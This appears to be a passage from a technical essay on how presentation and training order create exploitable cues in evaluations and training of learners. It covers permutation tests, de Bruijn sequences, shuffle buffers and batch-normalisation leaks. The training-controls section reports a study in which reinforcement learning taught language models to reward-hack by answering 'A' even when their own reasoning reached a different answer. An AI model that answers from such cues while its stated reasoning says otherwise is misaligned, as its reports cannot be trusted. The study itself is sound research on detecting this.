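The correction also becomes unstable when the blind baseline is high. With a baseline of 95%, a learner that scores 96% gets a corrected score of 20%, and one that scores 94% gets −20%. The correction covers only the rules the tester thought to try. It is most useful for recorded data, where nobody can change the order. Otherwise, removing the cue and retesting gives a clearer answer.

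### Testing in other orders

The fifth step is an order-permutation test, with repeated runs in the same order for comparison, because scores can vary a lot even when the order stays the same. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

A test that finds no reliable difference between orders may have been too small to detect one, so it does not show that order has no effect. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some limit, which the tester should choose before seeing the results. When Ku compared three ways of wording the prompt on 1,037 questions, his two smallest models showed no reliable differences, but neither passed any of its nine equivalence tests with a limit of two percentage points. A set of 77 questions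 was too small for such a test with any model.

Shuffling items breaks a task if their order carries meaning, as it did in the choices between money now and money later that Oh and Gobet shuffled. A tester who has already decided which items belong together can shuffle whole conversations or sessions and keep the order within each one.

Some cues, such as balanced totals or a correct answer that is always A, remain after any shuffle. Permutation therefore supplements the blind baselines but can't replace them.

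The sixth step applies to classifiers trained on part of the data and to prompts that the tester has adjusted on part of it. All the trials from one recording session, or all the questions about one passage, should be on the same side of the split. Each answer also has to occur in several blocks, which it did not in the 2017 EEG recordings. One drawback is that a data set with thousands of trials may have only a few dozen independent blocks. White and Power also found that block-wise splits can underestimate a classifier's accuracy.

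The same applies to the order of worked examples in a prompt. If a tester tries 24 orders and keeps the best, its score on those questions is partly luck, so the reported score should come from questions that weren't used to choose the order. Breaking this rule is among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final score as a starting point.

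### De Bruijn sequences

Random orders balance carry-over effects only on average. In *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*, Brooks gives an example in which condition A scores 100 after another A trial but 10 after a B trial. If half of the A trials follow another A trial and half follow a B trial, A averages 55. If seven out of ten follow another A trial, it averages 73, although the condition is the same.

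Brooks notes that a single list can balance every pair of neighbours exactly only if its length is

ac² + 1 trials,

where c is the number of conditions and a is how often each ordered pair occurs. With two conditions, this means 5, 9, 13 trials and so on. To build such a list, he draws a point for each condition and an arrow from every point to every point, including itself. A route that uses each arrow once gives a balanced order. For three conditions, A-A-B-C-C-B-B-A-C-A is one such route, and it contains all nine pairs.

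A Williams square balances neighbours across several orders, and without repeats. A de Bruijn sequence can balance longer stretches within a single order. It is a circular list in which every possible string of a given length occurs exactly once. The shortest one that contains every triple of zeros and ones is

00010111.

Reading three digits from each position in the circle 00010111 gives 000, 001, 010, 101, 011, 111, 110 and 100. The last two wrap around to the start. To use the circle as an ordinary list, the experimenter repeats the first two digits at the end, which makes ten trials. Each pair of answers is followed once by 0 and once by 1, so a rule that uses only the last two answers predicts the next one correctly half the time.

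Aguirre and colleagues proposed these sequences for brain imaging in *De Bruijn cycles for neural decoding* (2011). The brain often responds less to a picture that resembles the previous one, and researchers use this carry-over effect to find out which pictures a brain region treats as alike. This requires each picture to follow every other equally often. In a Penn Medicine news release, Aguirre explains that the participant "just sees random pictures", while the order contains a hidden pattern that the researchers can look for in the brain's response.

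*The endless visuomotor calibration of reach-to-grasp actions* describes an experiment in which people reached for an object at one of four distances. Across 145 trials, each of the 16 possible pairs of distances on consecutive trials occurred nine times. Every participant had a different sequence.

That precaution matters because short de Bruijn sequences are easy to recognise. The table gives the number of different circles for two answers.

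| Strings that occur exactly once | Length of the circle | Number of different circles |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 8 | 2 |
| Quadruples | 16 | 16 |
| Quintuples | 32 | 2,048 |
| Sextuples | 64 | 67,108,864 |

The two circles for triples are 00010111 and 11101000. Each has eight starting points, so there are only 16 possible ten-trial lists. A learner that had memorised both circles would have to guess the first three answers and one later answer, after which it would know which circle it was in. It could work out the other six, so it would average 4 × ½ + 6 = 8 out of 10 without looking at the items. With quadruples there are 256 possible lists of 19 trials, compared with 524,288 for coin tosses.

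Other balanced lists have similar weaknesses. Brooks gives an older example with six conditions, in which every group of six trials contains each condition once and begins with the condition that ended the previous group. If each condition had its own correct answer, a learner that knew this structure could always predict the first and last trials of a group. Its chances of predicting the four in between would be 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. It would average about 55% correct, compared with 17% for random guessing.

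Drawing a new list each time from all the possible balanced ones, as Brooks recommends, makes memorising harder but does not remove the cue completely. If each pair occurs nine times, a learner that had counted the pairs could work out near the end of the list which ones were left. De Bruijn sequences are therefore better for measuring carry-over effects than for testing whether a learner knows the answers, for which coin tosses are safer.

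### How many orders to run

A single order can distort a result even when random orders are fair on average. *Unbiased Analysis of Item-Specific Multi-Voxel Activation Patterns Across Learning* shows this with two pictures, each presented twice. In the order 1-1-2-2, showings of the same picture are one trial apart, while showings of different pictures are two trials apart on average. If the brain signal drifts, responses to the same picture will look more alike just because they are closer in time. Each of the six possible orders has some distortion of this kind, and only the average over all six is free of it.

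With more than a few items, nobody can run every order, so the tester has to take a random sample. Suppose they run J orders, R times each. If σₒ² is the variance between orders and σᵣ² the variance between repeated runs in the same order, the variance of the average score is

σₒ²/J + σᵣ²/(JR).

If the total number of runs, JR, is fixed, the second term stays the same however the tester divides the runs, and the first term is smallest when every run uses a new order. Repeating an order is useful only for estimating how much of the variation is ordinary randomness.

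In *Order Matters*, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points across different orders of the worked examples. The 95% margin of error for the average accuracy over J orders is then 1.96 × 2.0/√J percentage points. The last column of the table gives the probability that a sample of J orders includes at least one of the worst 5%.

| Orders | Margin for the average score | Chance of including one of the worst 5% |
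|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.8 points | 23% |
| 16 | ±1.0 points | 56% |
| 30 | ±0.7 points | 79% |
| 62 | ±0.5 points | 96% |

The number of orders to test depends on the purpose of the evaluation. About 16 are enough to estimate mean accuracy to within a point, but finding a rare bad order takes about 60. The International Network recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

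These margins assume that the tester knows the standard deviation. With five orders, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. With 16 orders, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.5 times.

Testing more orders doesn't make up for having few items. If a learner always gets the same 78 out of 100 questions right, every order gives 78%, but the margin of error for similar new questions is still about eight points either way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls the score on the test's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy without differing reliably in generalized accuracy.

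Treating every answer as independent hides this. Sixteen orders of 100 questions produce 1,600 answers, which would suggest a margin of only two points. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is how strongly answers to the same question agree. If they always agree, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 16, so the 1,600 answers are worth only 100 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 188.

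When items share a context window, one early mistake can affect every later answer. Each run should therefore be counted as one result, so 16 orders give 16 results. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that common methods for grouped data need about 50 groups, because with fewer they tend to understate uncertainty.

A small pilot can show how many repeats are worthwhile. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running 100 items ten times each. The tester calculates the variance of each item's score across runs, averages these variances over the items and divides by K, the planned number of runs. The result should be much smaller than the variance between the items' average scores.

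For example, suppose a model gets half of the items right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time. The variance within items averages (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, and the variance between items is 0.04. With four runs per item, the two sources contribute about equally, because 0.17/4 ≈ 0.04. With 40 runs, the within-item contribution is about a tenth of the between-item contribution. If each run uses a new order, the calculation also includes the effect of order.

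When a ranking is based on several tasks, the choice of tasks may matter more than presentation order. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) found that differences between tasks can account for most of the uncertainty in a combined score. When they do, testing more presentation orders would improve the ranking very little.

Recent official guidance covers the general statistics but not presentation order. In its guide, the International Network advises testers to run several trials per item, decide in advance how many items they need, and report the uncertainty. It also warns that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. The guide builds on NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which was open for comment until the end of March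 2026. The guide's advice on repeated trials doesn't mention changing the order of the items between trials.

An average over many orders can hide unstable answers. Suppose one learner always gets the same 75 of 100 items right, and another has an independent 75% chance of getting each item right in each order. Both average 75%, but the first gets 75 items right in all four of four orders, while the second gets only about 32 right in all four (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

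NIST found a similar contrast between two sets of reasoning questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on both sets, but they answered each question more consistently when it involved reading a small table than when it asked whether an argument was valid. The tester should therefore report the standard deviation between orders, the lowest and highest scores, and the share of items the learner got right in every order. That share falls as the number of orders rises, so the report should also give the number of orders.

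## Controls for training and what they cost

A tester can remove a cue from a test by reordering the items. But if the same cue was present in training, the learner has already been rewarded for using it and may keep trying to use it after it is gone.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced such a habit on purpose. They turned 1,266 maths word problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train models with up to 14 billion parameters. The correct option was always A in one version of the training and varied in position in the other. In both versions, only correct answers earned the reward for correctness, so checking those answers would not have revealed a problem.

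On 135 new questions with shuffled answer positions, Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% after the varied training and 31% after the always-A training. After the always-A training, it chose A 94% of the time. Some models could still solve problems but answered A anyway. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. A strict check of the numbers in its reasoning found that it did this on about 19% of questions.

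The bias towards A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 27% of the time after training with the correct answer in varied positions, and 77% after training with it always at A. Mishra and colleagues then gave the models 200 more training steps with varied positions. Several recovered on the maths questions, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general questions. The larger Qwen models mostly did not develop the bias in the first place. A cue that is always right is an extreme case, and weaker cues may do less harm.

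### What to vary during training

| Measure | Failure that it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffle the data before every epoch | The same items always follow each other, or the same topic always comes last | An uneven answer key |
| Redraw the option positions each time a question comes up | The model ties an answer to its letter | Cues in the wording or length of the options |
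| Mix classes and sources within each batch | The model leans towards whatever it saw most recently | Marks of the source inside each example |
| Draw the environment at random for each episode | The agent counts levels instead of looking at them | Features that all the environments share |
| Keep easy items in the late stages of a curriculum | The model answers by the stage of training | A link between difficulty and the answer |

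Shuffling the options once, before training, spreads the correct answers evenly across the letters, but each question's correct letter stays fixed. A model that trains on the same question several times can then memorise that letter. Something similar may have happened with MMLU-Pro, a public test with up to ten options per question. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the test's answer key doesn't favour any letter, yet *ABCD* (2026) found that many models score highest with the options in their published order. A model would gain little from a general preference for one letter when the key is even, so memorised letters are a plausible but unproven explanation. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) similarly attributes three models' lower scores after a shuffle to fixed orders in training data, but did not examine that data.

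The same precaution applies to any procedure that searches for whatever produces the right answer. *Programs-of-Layers* searched for better ways to run a model's layers on each question, with the answer options in a fixed order. Many of the solutions failed when the options were reordered, so they had produced the right letter without solving the problem.

Randomising the order of levels is sometimes not enough when training game agents. Mishra and colleagues describe an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When the coin moved, the agent still ran to the end. Shuffling the levels would not have prevented this, because the coin was in the same place in all of them, so the designer had to move it during training.

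No published experiment appears to have tested whether mixing easy items into late stages weakens a sequence cue, but the comment-moderation example shows how it could. In that curriculum, 1,000 clear comments (80% acceptable) came before 1,000 borderline ones (30% acceptable), and a rule that used only the stage scored 75%. Suppose the trainer starts with 500 clear comments and mixes the other 500 with the borderline ones. The rule now gets 400 right in the first stage and 800 of the 1,500 in the second, or 60% overall. Always answering "acceptable" scores 55% in both versions, so the advantage from knowing the stage falls from 20 percentage points to 5, and the model still starts with easy cases. To stop difficulty from being a cue, the trainer would also have to balance the answers at each level of difficulty.

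### Shuffle buffers that leave a file sorted

Large data sets often sit on disk in a meaningful order. A database may store all the negative examples before the positive ones. *Corgi^2* (Livne, Kaplun and colleagues, 2023) notes that images often come from video, so all the images in one stored block may come from a single clip.

Reading items from a disk in random order is slow, so many programs read the file from start to finish and shuffle only a small part at a time. *shuffle and repeat*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, describes the usual method. The program fills a buffer with the first items in the file, picks one at random and replaces it with the next item from the file. The page gives the example of a file of 10,000 items with a buffer of 1,000, and notes that a perfect shuffle needs a buffer as large as the file.

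Suppose the first 5,000 items in that file are cats and the rest are dogs. The first dog is item 5,001, which enters the buffer only after 4,001 picks, so the first 4,001 training examples are all cats. After that, each pick removes a cat with a probability equal to the share of cats in the buffer, and a dog takes its place. The number of cats left after t further picks is therefore about

1,000 × e^(−t/1,000).

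By the last 3,000 picks, only about 50 cats remain, so the network finishes every epoch training almost entirely on dogs. The last-label rule is right about 90% of the time on this "shuffled" data.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*, measured how training on files sorted by class affects accuracy. On restaurant and shop reviews with five possible ratings, two networks scored about 20% without shuffling, no better than always giving the same rating. With a buffer holding 10% of the data, they scored about 40%. On photographs in ten classes, networks trained with a buffer of the same relative size scored more than 50 percentage points lower than those trained on fully shuffled data.

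Xu and colleagues propose a method that uses the same amount of memory. It fills the buffer with blocks from random places in the file, then shuffles everything in it. If the cats and dogs are in 100 blocks of 100 and the buffer holds ten blocks, each bufferful contains five blocks of cats on average. The last-label rule's accuracy drops from 90% to about 55%. Some of the cue remains, because one bufferful might have seven blocks of cats and the next only four. A rule that always gave the more common label in the current buffer would score about 62%.

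Livne and colleagues run the procedure twice, once to rewrite the blocks with mixed contents and again during training. In the example, this lowers the last-label rule's score to about 50.5%. A trainer can check any loading program by recording the labels in the order they reach the network and scoring a few blind rules on them.

A single full shuffle may be enough for accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that networks learned about as fast from one shuffle before training as from a new shuffle every epoch. But with one shuffle, each item has the same neighbours in every epoch. Under that condition, Yang and colleagues' models began to recover from forgetting a document before they saw it again, and ruling out this effect requires reshuffling every epoch.

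### Leaks inside a batch

Networks usually process examples in batches and average the gradients. In most designs, one example in a batch can't affect the network's output for another. Batch normalisation, a technique common in image networks, is an exception. It replaces each internal value x with

(x − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value across the batch. Each output then carries a trace of the other examples, so the way the trainer groups examples can become a cue.

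*Batch Renormalization* (2017) demonstrated this by training a network on batches of 32 photographs, two from each of 16 randomly chosen classes. The network scored 67% on single test pictures, compared with 78.3% after training on random batches. Its score rose to 76.5% when the test batches also contained pairs, so it had come to depend on each picture having a partner from the same class. Splitting each pair between two halves of the training batch, and normalising each half separately, raised the score on single pictures to 77.4%. Mixing the classes in a batch therefore does not prevent this dependence if the mixture follows a rule.

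The best-known case comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) cropped each image in two ways and trained a network to match the two crops among many crops of other images. This task was meant to teach the network what the images showed. Its matching accuracy quickly passed 99.9%, but it got worse at classifying images in a separate check.

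Kaiming He and colleagues trained a network to pick out the matching crop of an image from a set of candidates. They divided each batch among several processors, which normalised their shares separately. Both crops of an image were normalised alongside crops of the same other images, so the group's μ and σ left a similar signature on both. The wrong candidates came from earlier batches and had other signatures, so the network could apparently find the match without comparing the pictures. The researchers then shuffled one set of crops before dividing it among the processors and restored the order afterwards. This put the two crops of each image in different groups, and the network learned useful features.

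*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes other ways that later methods dealt with the leak. SimCLR and BYOL, two contrastive methods from 2020, calculated μ and σ across all processors, so every crop got the same signature. Other methods used running averages for one of the two crops, or layer normalisation, which uses only the values within a single example. Transformers, including the one LeDoux trained, generally normalise within single examples too, so this leak mostly doesn't affect language models.

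It also affected ordinary object detection. *Rethinking "Batch"* describes a detector that examined many regions of one image as a batch. It scored 30.7 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, and shuffling regions from different images together raised the score to 41.7. Removing the normalisation from that part of the network gave 41.1, so nearly all of the loss had come from the grouping.

### An experiment with four training orders

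Animal experiments suggest a direct way to find out how training order affects a model. Yu and colleagues trained mice on different kinds of lists, then moved them all to random ones. Researchers could similarly train matched copies of a model in four orders and test them all on the same new random order.

The copies would start with identical weights and take the same number of training steps on the same two-choice items, half with each answer. Each model would also see the last 20 items with their correct answers, to give it a history. The orders would be:

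- fixed, with one random list of 50 answers repeated throughout;
- alternating, with the correct answer changing on every trial;
- random, with a coin toss for each trial;
- adaptive, with a program that estimates the model's habits and picks trials on which they fail.

After training, the experimenter would freeze the weights and give every model new items in the same order, set by coin tosses. The average score alone is not enough to identify a cue. The table shows three models that training might produce, each of which recognises the right answer on some share of the items.

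| Model | New items in alternating order | Random order, answer changes | Random order, answer repeats | Random order, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 70%, otherwise alternates | 100% | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Recognises 70%, otherwise guesses | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Recognises 90%, otherwise guesses | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first two models have the same average on the random test, but only the first has learned a sequence cue. It does better when the items follow its training order, and its errors in the random order are all on trials that break the training pattern. The second and third models differ only in how much they have learned. If the second reaches 95% with more training in its own order and still scores the same in every column, that order only slowed its learning.

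The random-trained models should also take the alternating test. If they improve on it too, models can pick up the pattern from the 20 earlier answers during the test, and the alternating group's advantage may not come from training. For the fixed order, the test compares new items arranged in the old sequence of 50 answers with new items in a random sequence.

The adaptive order needs a further control, because the program may change how often each answer or kind of item appears. Animal researchers use a yoked control in such cases. Here, a second model is trained on the same list the program produced for the first, so the order isn't adapted to the second model's own habits. If both models end up equally free of habits, the benefit came from the list rather than from adapting it to the learner.

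LeDoux's arithmetic experiment is the closest existing one. It compared two fixed orders, a reshuffled order and an order sorted by the answer. It had no adaptive order, and it tested the reshuffled and sorted orders with only one random seed each. Training on one of the fixed orders succeeded with five of six seeds and stalled at 20–25% accuracy with the sixth, so a single run per order could have given the wrong ranking. Ten seeds for each of the four orders, plus ten yoked models, would take 50 training runs, which is practical for small networks but not for large language models.

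### What the controls cost

Training in random order gives up any benefit a curriculum would have brought. The loss is probably small when there is plenty of data and time. LeDoux cites thousands of experiments by Wu and others in 2021, in which curricula brought only marginal benefits on clean data by the end of training. The loss can matter more when computation is limited, because the better curricula in Zhang and colleagues' experiments saved training steps. One compromise is to start with a curriculum and then switch to random order, which also gives the model time to unlearn patterns from the early stages.

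Xu and colleagues needed about 8.5 hours to shuffle 150 gigabytes of photographs, and storing a shuffled copy doubles the disk space. With their block method, each epoch took about 15% longer than with no shuffling, but the whole training run finished 1.5 times as fast as with a full shuffle first. Redrawing option positions takes almost no time or space by comparison, so there is little reason to omit it.

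Randomness makes a run harder to repeat. The trainer has to save the seed for every random choice, including the order of the blocks and the positions of the options. An adaptive order also depends on each of the model's responses. The simplest record is a log of what the model received, but even training from that log may not reproduce the same weights. LeDoux's software repeats a run exactly only in the same computing environment, and other hardware gives similar but not identical results.

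An adaptive order can itself become a cue, as the lists for mice did. If a program makes the model's habitual answer wrong 80% of the time, a model that always goes against its habit scores 80%. Lowering that rate to 60% lowers the score to 60%, but also weakens the correction. Holleman and colleagues generated their rats' lists 10,000 times to look for unwanted patterns, and throughout training they compared the rats' choices with those that simple habits would produce. A trainer using an adaptive order needs both checks, and should finish with trials whose correct answers are set by coin toss.
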